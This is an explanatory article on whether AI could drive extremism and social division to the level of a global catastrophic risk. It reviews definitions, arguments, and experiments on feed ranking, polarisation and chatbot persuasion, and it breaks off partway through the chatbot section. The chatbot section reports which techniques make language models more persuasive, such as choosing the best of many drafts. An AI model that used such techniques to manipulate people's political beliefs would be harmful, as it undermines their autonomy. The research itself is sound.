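# AI-driven extremism and social division as a global catastrophic risk

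## The claim, its terms and what counts as global

AI-driven extremism and social division are among the proposed sources of global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being or civilisation across the world. AI systems choose much of what people read and watch, hold private conversations with them, and can run large numbers of fake accounts. The worry is that these systems could spread conspiracy belief, hatred of political opponents and support for violence so widely that the damage would extend beyond a single country. Some policy organisations take the idea seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for US policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists the manipulation of information environments through synthetic media among the existing risks that AI makes worse.

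Countries go through riots, coups and civil wars while most of the world carries on, so the claim that social division could become a global catastrophe needs a threshold for what counts as global. Researchers and lawmakers have set very different thresholds. The published ones based on deaths range from ten million people to a quarter of humanity, and some definitions give no number.

### Where the line falls

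Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely defined a global catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Under their definition, a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify, but one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region escapes untouched. They deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for an exact cut-off. Later writers have tended to treat the upper figure as a minimum. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gave its threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion. The difference matters here because most large civil wars fall between the lower and upper figures.

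The book also doesn't make clear how widely a catastrophe must spread to count as global. Bostrom and Cirkovic sort risks on a grid by how many people they affect and how badly, and they put genocide in the local row. Yet their list of past global catastrophes includes the Nazi genocides and two Chinese civil wars, the An Shi Rebellion of the eighth century and the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864. The Taiping rebels followed a self-proclaimed messiah and fought to cleanse the world of "demons". The war killed more than twenty million people and took place almost entirely inside China. The list suggests that a large enough death toll makes a catastrophe global, wherever the people died.

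The US Congress set no numerical threshold in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. AI fits under the last of these, but civil conflict is not listed.

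Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the study that the Act requires, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, and so had to decide what counts as a setback to civilisation. They included civilisation collapse, a fairly rapid social and political break-up with a large loss of stability, generally accompanied by mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. They also included harms that build up slowly. They thought the ten-million figure was a poor fit. The definition behind it does not seem to cover cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, or cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million, so it appears to be meant for new events with a sudden onset, which excludes gradual damage. It also measures only deaths and money, although a catastrophe could ruin the stability of governments or the quality of people's lives. They kept the figure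 as one measure among several. Their objections apply more strongly to social division than to asteroids, because a society can lose its courts, elections and public order with comparatively few deaths.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, uses nearly the same definition as Congress: events that could significantly harm or even destroy human civilisation at the global scale. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) defended the lack of a numerical threshold, calling such cut-offs arbitrary. They also pointed out that the word "global" does little to define the term, since a terrorist attack that killed one tourist from each continent would bring grief to every part of the world. They preferred a definition that Baum had published with a co-author in 2014, under which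 a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. They conceded that this definition does not cover long-term effects, which they considered most important because a modest permanent loss can outweigh a huge one from which humanity recovers.

Other researchers have set much higher thresholds. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, traces a threshold of 10% of the world's population to the Global Challenges Foundation in 2016. It traces another, of 25% combined with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, to Kemp and colleagues in 2022. The review itself uses the 10% figure or, as an alternative, a change in humanity's future trajectory. Ten per cent of the world's population is now more than 800 million people. Covid-19,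 with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all, falls far short of that, as does the 1918 influenza pandemic, which on the highest estimate killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of those then alive.

Suppose a civil war kills one million people inside one country, a toll within the range of estimates for the Nigerian civil war of 1967–1970.

| Definition | Test | A civil war with one million deaths |
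|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little | Undecided on deaths; global if losses reach $10 trillion |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Significant harm or setback to civilisation at the global scale | Not global, unless its effects set back civilisation elsewhere |
| GCRI | Significant harm to civilisation, or its destruction, at the global scale | Not global, with the same exception |
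| Resilience definition that Baum and Barrett favour | The event exceeds the resilience of the global human system | Not global if the rest of the world absorbs the shock |
| Sundaram and Mani | 10% of world population, or a changed trajectory for humanity | Not global on deaths, by a factor of about 800 |

Economic damage can change the first answer. The US economy produces around $30 trillion a year, so a civil war that cut American output by a third for a single year would meet the financial threshold whatever its death toll. The same war in a poor country would fall far short. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a survey of 272 AI experts, uses a lower threshold for catastrophe of more than one million deaths, which puts this war exactly at the threshold. People can therefore agree about what AI might do to a country and still disagree about whether the result counts as a global catastrophic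 risk.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dictatorship. In the Act, Congress defined existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction. The difference matters for political dangers because a permanent worldwide tyranny that killed few people would be existential under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, which includes a permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life, but not under the Act's.

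### Extremism, hostility and belief

Extremism here means support for violence, or for the removal of basic rights, in the name of a group or doctrine, usually at the edge of politics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the forums of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The essay distinguishes fanaticism from extremism because scholars typically reserve "extremism" for movements outside the establishment, whereas fanaticism can also be at the centre of politics, and fanatics have taken over states. A ruling party may hold the same creed, with the same certainty, as an extremist gang that beats up members of a minority, but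 the party has an army and a police force to act on it.

The traits come in degrees and can vary independently. The essay gives the example of a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs without absolute certainty and so might still change his mind. Fanatical movements also include people who do not share the creed, such as opportunists and those who conform under pressure. An AI system that made people more certain, without making them hate anyone or accept violence, would therefore increase only one trait of fanaticism and would not by itself produce the most dangerous combination.

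Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to accept or commit political violence. One theory, which GCRI cited in its statement on the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, describes it as depluralisation, in which the person fixates on an increasingly narrow range of political concepts, such as white supremacism. On this theory, deradicalisation involves helping the person become comfortable with a wider range again. Because radicalisation is a change in an individual over time, a single survey cannot show it, even if it finds many extremists.

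Conspiracy belief is the belief, held against the available evidence, that a secret plot by powerful people explains an event. Subversion is covert effort to weaken a state or society from within by eroding trust, loyalty or institutions. A foreign agency that attacks a government while posing as local citizens is engaged in subversion, whereas a foreign broadcaster that attacks one under its own name is making propaganda.

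Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of political opponents, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Survey researchers commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer. A respondent rates each party, or its supporters, from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). The polarisation score is the difference:

affective polarisation = rating of own side − rating of the other side

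A voter who rates her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a score of 55, the difference between the two ratings. The country's figure is the average score across all respondents.

Subtracting one rating from the other can hide how hostile a voter is. A voter who rates her own party 90 and its rival 50 scores 40, as does one who gives ratings of 50 and 10, but the first likes her party and is indifferent to its rival, while the second is indifferent to his own party and loathes the other. For a risk that depends on hostility, the rating of the other party is the more relevant measure. The wording of the question also matters, because a respondent asked to rate a party may think of its politicians or of the neighbours who vote for it. The thermometer measures only feelings, so an experiment that lowers people's ratings of their opponents by five degrees has not shown that any of them would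 hurt an opponent.

### Four hard cases

Definitions like these can easily become labels for people one dislikes, so it helps to test them on unclear cases.

A non-violent movement may have convictions as firm as any fanatic's. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives Martin Luther King Jr. as an example of strong moral conviction without fanaticism. He held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. King is a fairly easy case because he had none of the fanatical traits. A harder case is a pacifist sect whose members are certain that they alone are saved and that everyone else serves the devil. The sect has the certainty and the division into good and evil, but without a willingness to use violence, even hateful beliefs do not lead to mass killing. It therefore falls outside both extremism and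 the most dangerous form of fanaticism, as long as it remains pacifist and does not try to take away anyone's rights.

Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. From 1953 the US Central Intelligence Agency gave LSD to people without their knowledge in a programme called MKUltra, and in 1973 its director ordered the files destroyed. An American who said in 1965 that the government was secretly drugging its citizens was right. That could still have been a conspiracy belief by the definition above, which depends on how well the available evidence supports a belief, not on whether the belief is true. Official inquiries in 1975 then made the same belief reasonable. The definition can therefore count a correct guess as a conspiracy belief while a government is hiding the proof. It works best for claims that good evidence contradicts, so a sound study of whether AI spreads conspiracy belief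 depends on choosing suitable claims.

The definitions are harder to apply to popular uprisings against corrupt governments. In 1986 crowds in Manila helped to drive out Ferdinand Marcos with very little bloodshed. They wanted their rights back, and the definition of extremism does not cover them. Romania in December 1989 is a less clear case, because people fought the security forces in the streets and the new authorities shot Nicolae Ceaușescu after a brief trial. A Romanian who came to accept that violence had radicalised, in the sense used here, and arguably supported violence in the name of a group. The definitions describe what people accept or do, not whether their cause is just. Rulers also like to call their critics subversive. A newspaper that openly prints true evidence of theft from the treasury will reduce trust in the government, but its work is not covert. A fall in trust is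 not by itself a harm, and in this case the government had not earned the trust.

Fierce disagreement in a stable democracy is the most common of these cases and the one people most often mistake for danger. Two citizens can want opposite laws on abortion and campaign hard for them without affective polarisation if each gives the other side 60 on the thermometer. If they gave each other 10, they would be polarised, but neither would be an extremist as long as both accepted lost elections and rejected violence. The fanaticism essay places hyper-partisan activists and conspiracy theorists in a vast middle ground between enlightened benevolence and fanaticism. Evidence that AI makes partisans dislike each other more therefore concerns this middle ground, and linking it to mass violence requires a further argument.

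### The direct argument

That argument involves three kinds of AI. Ranking algorithms decide which posts a social network user sees and in what order, often by predicting what the user will click on, answer or keep watching. Chatbots converse with one person at a time and can tailor what they write to that person's beliefs and doubts. Autonomous agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as opening accounts and posting from them, with little supervision. An AI swarm is a set of these agents that have lasting false identities and that coordinate and adapt to influence people. Someone chooses a swarm's goal, but a ranking algorithm may divide people without anyone intending it.

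The direct argument treats division as the cause of the catastrophe. It has four premises:

1. AI systems shift beliefs, or raise hostility, in large populations.
2. Such shifts produce violence or the failure of institutions.
3. The failure spreads from country to country, or strikes many countries together.
4. The total harm reaches the threshold for a global catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If someone gave each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all four being true would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The figures are only an illustration of how moderate doubts about each premise add up to a strong doubt about the conclusion. A conclusion that is probably false can still deserve attention when the stakes are this high.

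The premise about shifting beliefs has to be about what AI adds. People hated their opponents and believed in conspiracies long before social networks existed, so a high level of hostility among a platform's users is little evidence that its AI caused it. Experiments are more informative than surveys here because they can estimate how the same people would think and feel under a different algorithm or without the chatbot. Average effects can still miss changes in a small number of people. If a system with a billion users moved one in a million of them to violence, it would produce a thousand violent people, too few to register in average survey ratings of feelings towards opponents. A finding of no average effect on attitudes is therefore strong evidence against mass polarisation by that system, but only weak evidence against the radicalisation of a few users.

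Many obstacles can keep hostile feeling from turning into violence, including most people's reluctance to hurt anyone, the police, working courts, and political parties that accept election defeats. Anyone who claims that hostility leads to violence has to explain which of these would fail, and why.

How far a breakdown must spread depends on the threshold for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic counted the Taiping Rebellion as one, so on their usage a single sufficiently terrible civil war would be enough, even if it stayed within one country. Under the Act or GCRI's definition, the breakdown or at least its effects must cross borders. Reaching a threshold of 10% of humanity would take more than 800 civil wars of a million deaths each, or a route from division to something far deadlier, such as nuclear war. The premise about spread also contains two mechanisms that call for different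 evidence. Spread means that one country's breakdown causes the next, through refugees, trade, alliances or imitation. In a common shock, the same AI systems affect many countries at once, so breakdowns could happen together without causing one another.

A shorter version of the claim does not depend on mass unrest, or on social division in the ordinary sense. In the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the astronomer Martin Rees worried that synthetic biology could let a single fanatic make a lethal weapon without an organised network. If so, AI would only have to radicalise a few people with the right skills, rather than turn a population against itself. This version requires fewer people, but they need a weapon, and most of the risk then lies in their access to it.

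### The indirect argument and the attack of 6 January 2021

The indirect argument holds that AI raises the probability of catastrophe by dividing society, because a divided society responds worse to other dangers. This could be true even if nobody dies in political violence. People who distrust the health authorities may refuse a vaccine, and a parliament whose parties detest each other may fail to ratify a treaty. On this argument, division is what the field calls a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely but need not be one itself. The argument doesn't require unrest to spread abroad or political violence to kill ten million people, but it does require that some other danger arrives and that division makes a real difference to how people handle it.

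Researchers who study global risk had reasons to take this connection seriously before they considered AI. Bostrom and Cirkovic observed that much of the damage in many kinds of disaster comes from second-order effects on social order, so the risk of social collapse bears on the risk from a pandemic or nuclear terrorism. Willis and colleagues' list of the main factors behind changes in global catastrophic risk includes the maturity of global governance and coordination, and failures of human development that threaten the stability of societies. They also judge that AI could destabilise social and governance systems. None of this work measures how much a given amount of polarisation weakens a response, and the indirect argument depends on that quantity.

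Both arguments appear in an early GCRI statement, signed by Baum, Barrett and two colleagues. It responded to the attack of 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election as president. The signatories wrote that the attack appalled them as citizens and as experts on global catastrophic risk.

Their direct argument was about ideology. They wrote that the attack seemed to draw at least in part on a white nationalism that calls for the extermination of nonwhite people, and they cited pro-Holocaust messages that some of the attackers displayed. They also saw an eerie likeness to *The Turner Diaries*, a novel in which white nationalists overthrow the US government and then use weapons of mass destruction to kill all nonwhite people in the world. They concluded that a global genocide would be a global catastrophe, which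 is true under every definition above. But that establishes only how bad the outcome would be if people with such aims had the means. The novel is evidence of what some extremists want, but not of their ability to achieve it. The attackers held the Capitol for a few hours, and the statement does not explain how a movement like theirs would come to control a government or its weapons.

The statement's indirect argument is more modest and closer to things that had already happened. The attackers acted on an unfounded conspiracy theory that the election had been rigged for Biden. Some of them reportedly also called the Covid-19 pandemic a hoax, and some of the people spreading disinformation about the attack had also spread it about climate change. Baum and his colleagues inferred that the same system of disinformation fed the attack and obstructed work on global risks, because governing such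 risks depends on agreement about facts. The overlap between the audiences is suggestive, but it does not show whether or how much the conspiracy theories changed the United States' response to the pandemic or climate change.

The statement's signatories added that extremism, misinformation and anti-democratic movements are global phenomena, which is a first step towards the idea of many countries failing together. However, the statement does not provide the first premise of the direct argument. The signatories said the political trouble had partly technological roots, but they did not name the technology. They mentioned AI only later, alongside biotechnology, as one of the future threats that a country in this condition would have to face.

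## Do ranking algorithms make people more hostile?

AI ranks the feeds that billions of people read, so ranking algorithms are a good test of whether AI shifts beliefs or raises hostility in large populations. Researchers have run field experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and Bluesky, mostly with American users. They have found fairly consistently that ranking by predicted engagement shows people more hostile material, but their results conflict on whether that material changes how people feel about their opponents.

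### How a feed comes to favour hostile posts

A platform first collects the posts it could show a user, from accounts she follows and often from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first. With three kinds of reaction, the formula is:

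score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share)

Suppose a company gives a like a weight of 1, a share 5 and a reply 10. It might weight replies most heavily because conversations bring people back to the site. The table shows how many likes, shares and replies a model might predict per 100 views of three invented posts, and how the posts' scores change if the company cuts the reply weight to 1.

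| Post | Likes | Replies | Shares | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's photograph of a new puppy | 25 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 32 |
| A local newspaper's report on the school budget | 6 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 27 |
| A claim that the other party's voters are traitors | 5 | 8 | 2 | 95 | 23 |

With the original weights, the claim about traitors ranks first, although it gets the fewest likes. Eight percent of readers would reply to it, and a reply calling the author a disgrace adds as much to the score as one that agrees. With the lower reply weight, the claim ranks last. The formula has no term for hostility, and an engineer who only wanted livelier conversations could have chosen the original weights.

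Ranking can also change what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone, including readers whose beliefs stay the same.

Real feeds show a tendency similar to the one in the example. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which. They rated the algorithm's choices as more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard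 deviations, and users said they wanted them less than the chronological ones. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a later study of 715 X users. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them.

Bluesky lets outsiders write feeds for its users, so William Brady and colleagues could test ranking algorithms they had built themselves rather than audit a platform's existing one, as Milli and colleagues did. Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological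 feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People given the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently from the other participants. Brady interpreted this to mean that ranking changes the information people see more reliably than it changes their behavior, at least over two months.

### Effects on the feeling thermometer

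The best-known null results come from the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, in a study of more than 20,000 people on each platform. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation did not detectably change. Researchers on the same project also showed Facebook users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) again found no effect on polarisation.

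Meta's involvement raises the suspicion that it might have influenced the results. NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a New York University research centre, says that Meta could refuse a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and could not censor the findings. A separate problem is that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, so the comparison group did not have quite the ordinary algorithm.

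Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's ranking algorithm on and used a browser extension to change only how many hostile posts people saw (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. In one experiment (727 people), the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other (529 people), it added about eleven a day that matched the user's own politics. After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group did, on a 100-degree thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).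 The true effects could therefore be trivial or nearly twice as large.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree shift is meaningful and roughly equals three years of natural change. The comparison can mislead because the effect must level off or fade. If every week of extra hostile posts cooled people's feelings by another 2.5 degrees, someone who started at 30 would reach zero in about twelve weeks, and long-standing users of X plainly do not all reach zero. The extra anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared by the survey at the end.

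Piccardi and colleagues showed how hostile posts affect readers, but not how many of them X's algorithm adds. They found that political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but that posts flagged as hostile drew no more than other political posts. Engagement ranking on X may therefore increase hostile content mainly by showing users more political posts.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president,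 Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move opinions back. Affective polarisation did not change with a switch in either direction.

The longest test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It tried five alternative rankings, meant to be better for society, on the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Participants warmed to the other party but also cooled towards their own, so hostility fell by less than 1.5 degrees. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

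| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | 727 | 1 week | Other side 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added on X | 529 | 1 week | Other side 2.5 degrees colder |
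| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Chronological order affected the whole Facebook feed, reducing uncivil posts but increasing political ones, which could push feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and found an effect within days. Stray and colleagues also selected posts by their content, and they too found a change in thermometer ratings.

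Participants' earlier use of ranked feeds also matters. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Most Facebook users in 2020 had used ranked feeds for years, so if ranking has a lasting influence, we would expect a null result from switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people who had opted for a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that the survey missed. Lasting influence also cannot explain why switching the algorithm *on* left affective polarisation unchanged. A more likely explanation is that feelings about parties are older and more rigid than opinions about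 a current court case.

Short exposure is less likely to explain the lack of effects in the three-month Facebook experiment, because effects appeared in the one-week study. Stray and colleagues also cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over ten years.

The most serious limitation of all these experiments is that they randomise individuals. Suppose one user in a thousand gets a calmer feed. Her friends, her newspaper and her member of Congress still write for the old algorithm, and she still reads what they write. If the platform changed everyone's feed, they would have a reason to change what they write, and studies of this design can't measure that effect. Milli and colleagues raise this limitation about the Facebook study, but mention a wider effect only as a possibility. Stray and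 colleagues raise it about their own study, and expect the full effect to be larger than the one they measured. Nobody has measured the full effect, which would require a platform to randomise whole regions or countries and keep the change going long enough for politicians and journalists to notice.

Platforms also differ. X is unusually political, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured conservative posts for users of both parties. Bluesky's users lean left. Findings about either may not apply to Facebook, and American findings may not apply to a country on the verge of mass violence, such as Myanmar before the army's attacks on the Rohingya in 2017.

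### Echo chambers and rabbit holes

People create much of the political separation online themselves, although a popular account says that algorithms seal them inside echo chambers, where they meet only views like their own. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that many political news links on Facebook and Instagram reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in their audit by what users said they wanted to see, the resulting feed was less angry, but it contained fewer tweets from the other side and no less hostility towards that side.

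X's algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts, which the echo-chamber account would not predict. These posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. Seeing more of the other side is unlikely to reduce dislike if the posts are the ones most likely to start a fight. Like-minded content can also increase dislike, since the hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added came from the reader's own side and still made people colder toward the other side. How a post portrays opponents may matter more than which side wrote it.

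According to the related "rabbit hole" theory of radicalisation, YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extremist channels. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached such channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for this material. This weakens the theory, but recommendations may still radicalise the rare viewer who was not looking. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies the effect of ranking using a mathematical model and controlled experiments. When a ranking both rewarded engagement and was personalised, audiences became more polarised and chose more ideologically extreme items, though choosing an extreme article in an experiment does not show that someone accepts political violence.

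### Polarisation before the feed

Sceptics point out that affective polarisation in the United States was rising before Facebook existed. By Stray and colleagues' figures, it has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, and Facebook was absent for roughly the first half of that time. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, the group least likely to use the internet and social media. In a later comparison of rich democracies, they found that it had fallen in several, including Germany and Sweden, where people use the same platforms. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Andrew Guess, cites the 2020 experiments as further evidence and suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame.

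The timing shows that something other than ranking started the rise in hostility. American parties had been sorting themselves by race, religion and region, and cable news had arrived, well before platforms began ranking feeds. But the timing doesn't rule out that ranking adds to hostility now.

Those who think ranking amplifies hostility reply that it can also affect older people indirectly. A pensioner who has never opened X still watches politicians and journalists who spend their day on it. If ranking rewards them for insults, she will hear the insults on television. This is plausible but hard to test, because it predicts harm among users and non-users alike. Gauthier and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2018 experiment, in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But that result reflects the effect of Facebook as a whole, including friends, groups and news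 links, so it cannot isolate the effect of ranking. It also doesn't explain why polarisation fell in Germany.

### Ranking for agreement

Ranking formulas can favour insults by accident, but a company can instead use bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose the software predicts approval separately for left-wing and right-wing readers and ranks each post by the lower figure. The puppy might get 40% and 38%, the school budget 20% and 18%, and the claim about traitors 45% from one side and 2% from the other. Their scores would be 38, 18 and 2. The claim about traitors would rank last because high approval from one side can't make up for low approval from the other.

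Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses the same idea to decide which corrections to publish. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate them. The software models each rating roughly like this:

rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for the approval that a note gets because it suits one political camp. The software publishes a note only if the remaining helpfulness is high enough, which in practice requires good ratings from people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik et al., 2022) tested an early version and reported that the notes helped people understand misleading posts and reduced the spread of those posts. This is evidence about false claims rather than hostility, since a reader can accept a correction and still dislike the other party as much as before.

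The best evidence on hostility is Stray and colleagues' experiment, but it supports bridging less strongly than their overall result might suggest. The arm closest to bridging replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. On its own, this had no significant effect on polarisation, and neither did moving up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Only two rankings had significant effects. One added news from a balanced list of credible outlets, and the other promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. All five estimates were in the same direction, so bridging may well work a little, but the study was too small to confirm its effect separately.

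Brady and colleagues' redesigned Bluesky feed reduced the reach of a small group of extreme and very active accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that its users saw less toxic and less political content than people on the engagement feed, and enjoyed the platform more. A company has little reason to adopt a ranking that drives its users away, and the findings on how users respond are mixed. Stray and colleagues' rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and raised it on X by 0.32 minutes, but participants reported slightly worse experiences overall.

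These redesigns give a rough idea of how much ordinary ranking contributes. If changing the feed narrows the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, the usual feed was keeping it about that much wider. The premise that AI raises hostility in large populations is therefore probably true, but the effect is small. The evidence that AI shifts opinions is stronger, though it comes mainly from one platform in one summer. Because a change of a degree or two is so small, the case for catastrophic risk depends almost entirely on the next premise, that such shifts lead to violence or the failure of institutions.

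These findings apply to feeds that companies built to hold attention. An owner or government that wanted people to hate each other could go much further than Piccardi and colleagues, who added eleven posts a day for a week. Nobody knows what such a feed would do to a country over several years, and an ethics committee would probably not approve an experiment to find out.

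## Can chatbots spread conspiracy belief and radicalise people?

A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that already exist, whereas a chatbot writes its own arguments. Those arguments could change someone's opinion on a political issue, make them believe (or stop believing) a conspiracy theory, or move them towards violence. Evidence of one of these effects is not evidence of the others, though people often conflate them. Someone can change their mind about rail fares without coming to believe a conspiracy theory, and most people who believe one never hurt anyone. Researchers have measured changes of opinion in tens of thousands of people and changes in conspiracy belief in several thousand. The evidence on violence is limited to simulated conversations, a theoretical model and a handful of real cases.

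### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues in total. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

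The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the comparison group, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them by 9.1. An effect of ten points means that the average rating rose by ten, say from 45 to 55, not that one person in ten changed sides. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

Hackenburg and his colleagues also measured what made a model more persuasive. In the table below, "post-training" means the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text, to shape how it behaves.

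| Difference between models or instructions | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The tiny gain from tailoring goes against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting what it knows about them. The gain from picking replies matters more for controlling persuasive AI, because it made a small open model as persuasive as GPT-4o's August 2024 version. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any company's safeguards.

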